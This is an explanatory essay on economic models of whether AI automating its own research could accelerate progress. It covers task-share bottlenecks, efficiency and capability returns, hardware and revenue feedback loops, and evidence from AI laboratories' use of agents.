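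He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the time short would help researchers distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

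### Tasks that no number of instances can do

Coordination doesn't help with a task that AI can't do at all. In the usual research equation, a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability, written α, is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much research work AI does on its tasks per unit of inference compute. The model combines the tasks using the constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.61, which makes them complements, so a shortage of work on one task limits the value of work on the others.

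If human labour is *L* and AI labour is unlimited, research capacity can't exceed

***L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))**

At σ = 0.61 the exponent is about 2.56. Research capacity is then at most about 5.9 times what the people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent. The full formula also gives the result for limited amounts of AI labour:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
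|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 23 | 31 | 35 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |

If AI can do half the tasks, a laboratory with a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour gains only 8 per cent from running unlimited instances. It would gain more than twelvefold from a model that could do 90 per cent of the tasks, with the same amount of AI labour.

The ceiling rises steeply for two reasons. When AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, all the people can move to the last tenth, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The abundant AI work on the other tasks also partly makes up for the shortage of work on the remaining ones, which raises the ceiling another 37-fold.

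The second effect depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0, abundant AI work would not make up for any shortage, and the ceilings would be 2 and 10. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. Tadepalli says nobody has estimated the value of σ that the model needs, and takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. The figure of 370 therefore illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast.

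### Two conditions for acceleration

In Tadepalli's model, both efficiency and capability improve as AI technology advances. If *A* now stands for the general level of that technology, efficiency grows as *A*^*η* and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as *A*^(−*μ*). With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

**efficiency returns = *λη* ÷ *β***

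**capability returns = *λμ* ÷ ((1 − σ)*β*)**

The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. If either is below 1, it eventually slows progress, however high the other is.

Efficiency gains alone move a laboratory to the right along one row of the table. Each gain adds less than the last, because people still have to do the same share of tasks and there are no more people to do them. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*, in which activities that don't improve take up a growing share of the total cost as others get cheaper.

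With the same chips, greater capability can raise research capacity only so far. If AI labour is ten times human labour, research capacity can't exceed 11 times what people do alone, because there are only 11 units of labour to spread over all the tasks. A model that can do more tasks lets the laboratory use its labour better, but once no task is short of labour, a further rise in capability adds nothing.

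A real software improvement may raise both efficiency and capability, but Tadepalli's definitions draw an unusual line between the two. If an AI writes better code with the same compute, that counts as efficiency, because it produces more useful output on a task AI could already do. Capability increases only when AI can do a task it could not do before. An AI that became far better than any person at choosing experiments would therefore count as more efficient, and Tadepalli's model leaves out any acceleration from such superhuman judgement. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for people. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply and the question would return to the simpler feedback loop.

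In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a separate model that covers fields from cancer treatment to software. The model depends on similar quantities: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the speed of automation matters. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. But in the model, higher output also pays for more research, so the simulation does not test what software can do with a fixed stock of chips.

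### Estimates of the two returns

The returns can be estimated from past growth rates, much as *r* is. For the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks (about 2.5× a year) by the growth rate of research staff (about 2.4× a year). Expressed as the continuous growth rates that the model uses, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The calculation assumes AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer, so the result depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. In METR's test suite, the share of work in tasks longer than *T* hours falls roughly as *T*^(−1.31) for *T* above four. Each doubling of the horizon in that range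 therefore moves about 60 per cent of the remaining human work to AI.

The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but part of this growth came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software, so a doubling would take about nine and a half months if chips were held fixed. The capability returns come to 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli repeats the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from a plausible range for each:

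| | Best estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations. Only the efficiency returns are too low in 37 per cent, only the capability returns in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of acceleration. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

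The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which Tadepalli considers a more robust result. Efficiency growth is also the main source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing its rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

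The estimate of 2.5× a year averages four very different figures. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, which is 3.2× a year after adjusting for better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. One of these counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale and is just 1.09× a year. Using only the price data would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. Using Roodman's price trend instead, which is 8.7× a year after adjusting for better chips, would raise them to about 2.5, but falling profit margins may explain part of that trend.

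### How far the estimates depend on task length

The capability figure depends on how well METR's tasks represent real research. METR measured the lengths of only 96 of them by timing skilled people, and only 15 of those are longer than four hours. None is longer than 18.5 hours, so the data can't show how much work consists of tasks that take weeks.

The exponent of 1.31 also depends on the cut-off. It falls to 0.73 if the fit starts at two hours and to 0.52 if it starts at one hour. With an exponent of 0.52, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still enough. They are also enough, at about 1.35, if the exponent is 1.31 but σ is 0. If the exponent is 0.52 and σ is 0, the returns are only about 0.5.

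METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their mix of lengths isn't a sample of researchers' daily work. The tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Tadepalli checked the exponent against two other collections and got 1.87 for tasks from open-source software projects and 1.34 for tasks from 44 occupations. Neither collection consists of AI research, and the software study's organisers asked for tasks of no more than two hours.

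The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. An expert may need ten minutes to decide which of two experiments is more promising, but a day to copy a set of results into a new format. If choosing the experiment is harder for AI than copying the results, AI with a longer horizon will automate less research than the calculation implies.

The 50 per cent success rate matters less where a reliable checker exists, because ten independent attempts at 50 per cent give a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success. Tadepalli also notes that METR found the same doubling time at 80 per cent reliability, and only the growth rate enters the calculation. But without a checker, somebody still has to find out which attempts failed.

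The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is experiments, since the model uses compute only to run AI researchers. Counting experimental compute as part of past research effort roughly corrects for this, and raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15. The efficiency returns then fall to 0.8, which is too low for acceleration. Few of the simulations come close to 1.15, because it is the upper end of Tadepalli's range for research effort.

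The two growth rates also cover different periods. Most of the staff data start in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012. The best estimate is only 7 per cent above the threshold, so a small error from this mismatch could mean the true value is below it. The estimates support Tadepalli's claim that acceleration is plausible, but we can't conclude from them whether it is more likely than not.

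### Laboratories that already run many agents

Leading developers now run enough agents that we can compare the theory with practice, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000.

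These figures measure how long agents run, not how much research they do. OpenAI also reports that agents succeed more often than they did in January, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still accounts for a minimal share of what agents write. People set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

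That fits a model in which people keep the tasks AI can't do, and OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks. Researchers who run experiments now run more of them on average than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute supply also grew a lot over that time, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

Anthropic, which says it runs roughly 30,000 agents at once, has tried to measure automation more directly. According to Tadepalli, its index divides the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the categories and published only totals,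 so outsiders can't check which tasks changed.

If AI could do 26 per cent of tasks without people, unlimited instances would raise research capacity at most 2.2-fold at σ = 0.61. The true share could be lower, since people supervise the work that Claude leads, or higher, since agents also help with much of the rest. For Tadepalli's capability condition, how fast the share rose matters more than its level. But the company's research compute and models both improved over those six months, so the increase doesn't show how fast capability would rise on fixed chips.

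Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Engineering has changed most so far. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude produces it, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and reviewing it took the other half, instant code would only double the engineer's output. More instances writing code would then lengthen the review queue, though instances that could review code reliably would shorten it.

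Estimates differ on how much such gains speed up overall AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observes. If the observed gain is fourfold, as in the title, staff would have to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research thinks it would be enough for staff to work five times as fast, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies a figure of about eight.

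These guesses are about faster workers, not more workers. Five times as many researchers would get less done than the same researchers working five times as fast, because the larger group would duplicate some of its work. If λ is 0.6, a laboratory would need about 15 times as many researchers to match a fivefold increase in speed, even before it ran short of experiments.

A more direct test would give agents whole research projects and ask experts to judge the results. Suppose agents do all the engineering on two open research questions, but the experts reject both results.

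Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail at both a quarter of the time. If the real rate were 5 per cent, a laboratory that ran 50 such projects would probably get at least one good result, but somebody with the experts' judgement would have to read the results to find it.

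## How forecasts combine software and hardware

Forecasts include the research that AI systems do on a fixed stock of chips, but also developers' purchases of more chips, chip makers' improvements to them, and the AI revenue that pays for both. Forecasting models differ mainly in which of these factors respond to AI progress and which follow a path the modeller sets in advance.

### Davidson's model of 2023

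Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes an early model that covers software and hardware together. Its central quantity is effective compute, the product of spending on chips, price-performance and software quality. All three can grow faster as AI improves, because investors spend more when AI is worth more and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. The modeller must assume how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do a given share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from each in 2020.

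Davidson measures the speed of AI progress by the time it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of these tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. A task counts as automated only if there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does it. An AI that can do half of all tasks therefore automates almost nothing if the world's chips can run only one copy of it.

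Davidson calculated that renting chips with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour at the prices of the time. He expected AI to be cheaper than people almost as soon as it could do their work. But he warned in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that chip supply would then be the main limit on how many AIs people could run. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 was a small example of this.

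His model also limits how much instances can raise economic output. If machines, buildings and technology stay the same, even infinite cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

Forecasters have better evidence now than in 2023, when they had to guess how much computing human-level work would need, often by comparison with the brain. Current forecasts start from measured abilities, such as METR's time horizon. The estimated cost of an instance depends heavily on the measure used. With Epoch AI's brain-based estimate for OpenAI's chips in 2025, computing equivalent to one brain costs about $9 an hour at the price OpenAI paid. With Epoch's main estimate of 7 million digital workers, an hour of work costs about 55 cents.

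### Three later models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a model in which most progress comes from software. Research progress depends on coding labour, experimental compute and *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments. AI takes over coding first and later surpasses people in taste. The modeller sets the growth of chips and human staff in advance, and AI in the model does not design chips, build factories or earn money to buy more hardware. Progress can still keep speeding up with a fixed stock of chips if each software improvement raises research taste enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

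Epoch AI's GATE model centres on investment. It assumes that society divides its output between consumption, chips, research and other capital in the way that serves it best over time. More effective compute allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output, and higher output pays for more compute. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the stock of chips grows gradually. Investment in the model is far higher than today's because the model's decision-maker foresees the benefits of automation. Real investors are less certain of those benefits, much of which would go to other people.

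The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues joins several kinds of research in a network, so that progress in one raises productivity in the others. An early version, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, presented as slides, shows how this works. It has a simple equation for AI labour:

**AI labour = software quality × number of chips × quality of each chip**

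Software and chip quality improve through research, like any other idea. The number of chips grows only when somebody spends part of the economy's output on them, and old chips wear out. With the slides' estimates, growth becomes explosive if

**0.5*f*_A + *f*_Y + *f*_S + 5*f*_h > 1**

where the *f*s are the shares of tasks that AI does in general research (A), ordinary production (Y), software research (S) and chip research (h). Full automation of software research contributes 1, which only just reaches the threshold. If AI also does 5 per cent of the tasks in each of the other three sectors, the total rises to about 1.33. Chip research supplies 0.25 of the extra 0.33.

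Growth would therefore still become explosive if the returns to software research were as low as 0.7, although a software loop with those returns would fade on its own. In the same formula, automating just over a fifth of chip research would be enough to make growth explosive, even if AI did nothing else. That result depends on the weight of 5, which comes from the history of Moore's law. The weight would be lower if chip makers are running out of easy improvements, or if much of their past progress came from equipment rather than researchers' thinking.

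The threshold in the slides comes from a model in which all capital wears out completely in each period. Every chip is then new, so a better design reaches the whole stock at once. The model therefore leaves out the difference between software and hardware that delays real progress. The formula can be used to determine whether growth would eventually become explosive, but it gives little indication of when. The six years in the 2026 paper come from a simulation instead.

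| Model | What responds to AI progress | What the modeller sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Spending, chip quality, software | Compute needed for each level of automation | About three years from 20% to full automation |
| AI Futures | Software, coding labour, research taste | Chips and human staff | Progress can speed up on fixed chips if taste improves fast enough |
| GATE | Investment, chips, software, output | Compute needed to automate each task | Very high investment pays for itself |
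| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Software, chips, general technology, output | Share of tasks AI does in each sector | Singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere |

### Three feedback loops

The network contains several loops that could start at different times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

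| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ |

Forethought expects the loop in software research to start first, followed by the loops in chip research and then factory work. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI developers can observe their own work and produce the data needed to automate it. Chip researchers often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and they have to test designs in the physical world. Factory work also needs capable robots, which have improved slowly.

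The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to keep speeding up once it starts. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so the loop can keep growing without brilliant discoveries, and any improvement in the robots makes it accelerate. Shortages of raw materials could prevent this, though new technology has more than made up for them in the past. For chip technology, Forethought relies on the same history of hardware research as the 2025 slides, which showed that doubling all research inputs gave about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

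Forethought estimates that the software and chip technology loops together have a 75 per cent chance of speeding up, and that all three loops together have a 90 per cent chance. It calls these figures very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The estimates of room for growth are at least as uncertain. Most of the trillionfold growth estimated to be possible in software comes from a guess that algorithms could become ten million times as efficient as human learning.

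The later loops require money as well as time. Replacing all the chips in operation at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $310 billion to $420 billion at that year's prices. If AI designed a chip with twice the computing power per dollar, doubling the world's computing power would still cost half that sum, plus the cost of buildings and power. Manufacturers would also have to adapt their factories before they could deliver the first chip.

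Progress that relies on factories would also involve more countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to begin in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. The chip technology loop would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the production loop might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

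Progress can become very fast even if some of the loops are weak. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and the hardware loops drive later growth. In another, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots have built enough factories to speed it up.

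### Solomonoff's researchers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a hardware loop and imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. He saw that training the first one would be very expensive and the next very cheap, because the first one's memory could be copied, though someone would still have to buy the hardware to run them.

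Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on machines. Then

*dc*/*dt* = *Rx*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *kc*

The first equation covers purchases, and the second describes researchers who make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose *k* so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. Once machines have doubled the research community, *x* next doubles in about two years. Each dollar then buys more machines, and in the equations the community becomes infinite at a definite date.

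When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community, and the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. This takes about 11 years when *R* is 0.1 and a little over 21 when *R* is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because researchers have more time to make the machines cheaper.

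If spending is zero, *c* stays at 1, because nobody buys new machines even though human research makes computing cheaper every year. Better chips also don't improve the machines already in use, since *x* affects only new purchases. The software loop can run without new hardware purchases, and its improvements apply to existing machines.

Ord's version of the case omits spending and starts with a doubling that takes two years, so the doublings reach infinity after four years. He lists the practical obstacles: each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and capital, new manufacturing methods take a long time to introduce, and physics eventually sets a limit.

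Solomonoff's forecast of hardware prices was quite good. In 1985, he expected the computing power of a brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's brain-based estimate implies nearly five H100s per brain, or about $125,000. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff admitted that his starting price might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would explain most of the difference. His assumption that spending would be $10 million a year was much less accurate, since a single large AI developer now spends far more than that in a day.

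### How strong the software loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses data from 2026 to estimate whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their equations *C* stands for capability, not compute. Human staff and compute of every kind stay fixed, and acceleration is self-sustaining if

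**return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1**

The return to research is much like *r*. It is 1 on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The relation between training compute and scores on the index gives an estimate of 6.5 for the last term, which means that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

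At that value, an efficiency gain that raises the score by 4.5 points doubles research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The estimate assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 per cent instead of 100 per cent.

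The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and a wider METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Staff are also only one input to research. If people account for a third of research spending and compute accounts for the rest, a 9 per cent gain in their productivity raises total research effort by about 3 per cent.

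But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. The authors think the figure is probably rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Needed gain in research effort per index point |
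|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models) | 18% |
| 3× (used in the calibration) | 15% |
| 10× (Anson Ho of Epoch AI, all stages of training) | 7% |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the estimate of 9 per cent would already be above the threshold. So we can't tell from this evidence whether the loop is sustaining itself, even if we accept the survey. In a short note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

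Another way to estimate the middle term is less favourable to acceleration. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models suggest that one more index point is worth roughly as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more instances. Under the model's assumptions, the loop could then sustain itself only if inference compute for AI researchers took up at least half of research spending. Its actual share is unknown but probably still much lower.

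The authors therefore ask AI companies to publish the following:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how quickly algorithms are improving
- research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each has changed
- the share of technical advances that AI made, and how well AI does on real training problems without help
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity

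Companies could easily provide the spending figures, since they already keep accounts. But the figures would reveal a good deal about a company's strategy, which may be why companies have published so few.

### What happens if the chips are frozen

The table models a hypothetical developer whose AI systems already do all its research and whose first doubling of efficiency would take six months on its present chips. It uses the simple feedback equation, in which research needs no chips for experiments, with a parallelisation exponent of 0.4 and an idea-difficulty exponent of 0.6. With these values, each doubling takes longer than the last if the developer adds no chips.

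In the first row the number of chips is fixed, and in the second it grows 2.5× a year. In the last two rows, each doubling of efficiency also brings in enough revenue to buy 19 per cent more chips than the trend provides. The 19 per cent figure is invented. The extra chips arrive at once in one of these rows and after two years in the other, which is about the time it takes to build a large data centre.

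| After three years | Chips | Efficiency | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1× | 24× | 24× |
| On trend | 16× | 125× | 1,950× |
| Revenue buys more, at once | 69× | 383× | 26,000× |
| Revenue buys more, after two years | 23× | 141× | 3,200× |

After three years, software improvements let the frozen stock of chips run 24 times as many instances, compared with 16 times as many from buying chips on trend with unchanged software. Combining purchases with software improvements gives a far larger gain than either alone, because the extra chips also run more researchers, who make software about five times as efficient as it would otherwise be. The two-year delay removes most of the benefit of the extra revenue within the three years.

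If we swap the two exponents, the software loop speeds up even with a fixed number of chips, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 46 months. If the number of chips grows 2.5× a year, this happens after 25 months. Spending extra revenue on chips shortens the time to 17 months if they arrive at once, but makes almost no difference if they take two years, because a software loop this strong would be over before the new data centres opened.

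People who expect fast acceleration on fixed chips believe that software advances speed up further software research enough to cause it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, this loop may differ from earlier ones, such as better chips running better chip design tools, because AI could do more of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

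Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to take over the harder tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Even a feedback loop that fades could produce several years' worth of progress before anyone could build more factories.

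People who expect hardware and the wider economy to determine how fast AI progresses doubt that software can keep improving without larger training runs, because some past software gains appeared only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stayed at 100 units, capability could not exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became. Ten times the compute would raise that limit a hundredfold.

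A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back research in a similar way, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model. Buying more chips may also get harder. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Compute spending also can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere, because algorithms are easy to test automatically and most work in the economy is not. The software loop could then speed up without faster growth in revenue, and therefore in the supply of chips. It would have to succeed with roughly the chips already in place.

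If revenue follows capability, it could make up for a software loop that is too weak on its own. With a gain of 9 per cent per index point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, short of the 1 it needs. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that includes spending on chips, but they haven't yet estimated it. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, their formula implies that a developer's budget would need to grow by about 4 per cent per index point to make up the difference. If heavy buying raised chip prices, so that doubling spending bought only 1.59 times as many chips, the budget would need to grow by about 6 per cent per index point.

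OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. If each index point raises revenue by 6 per cent, tripling it would take 18 points, slightly more than Claude gained between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The economic loop may therefore already be strong enough to matter. But revenue also grew because more people used the same models, and much of the money for chips comes from investors, who base their funding on what they expect AI to earn and could withdraw it before the chips are built.
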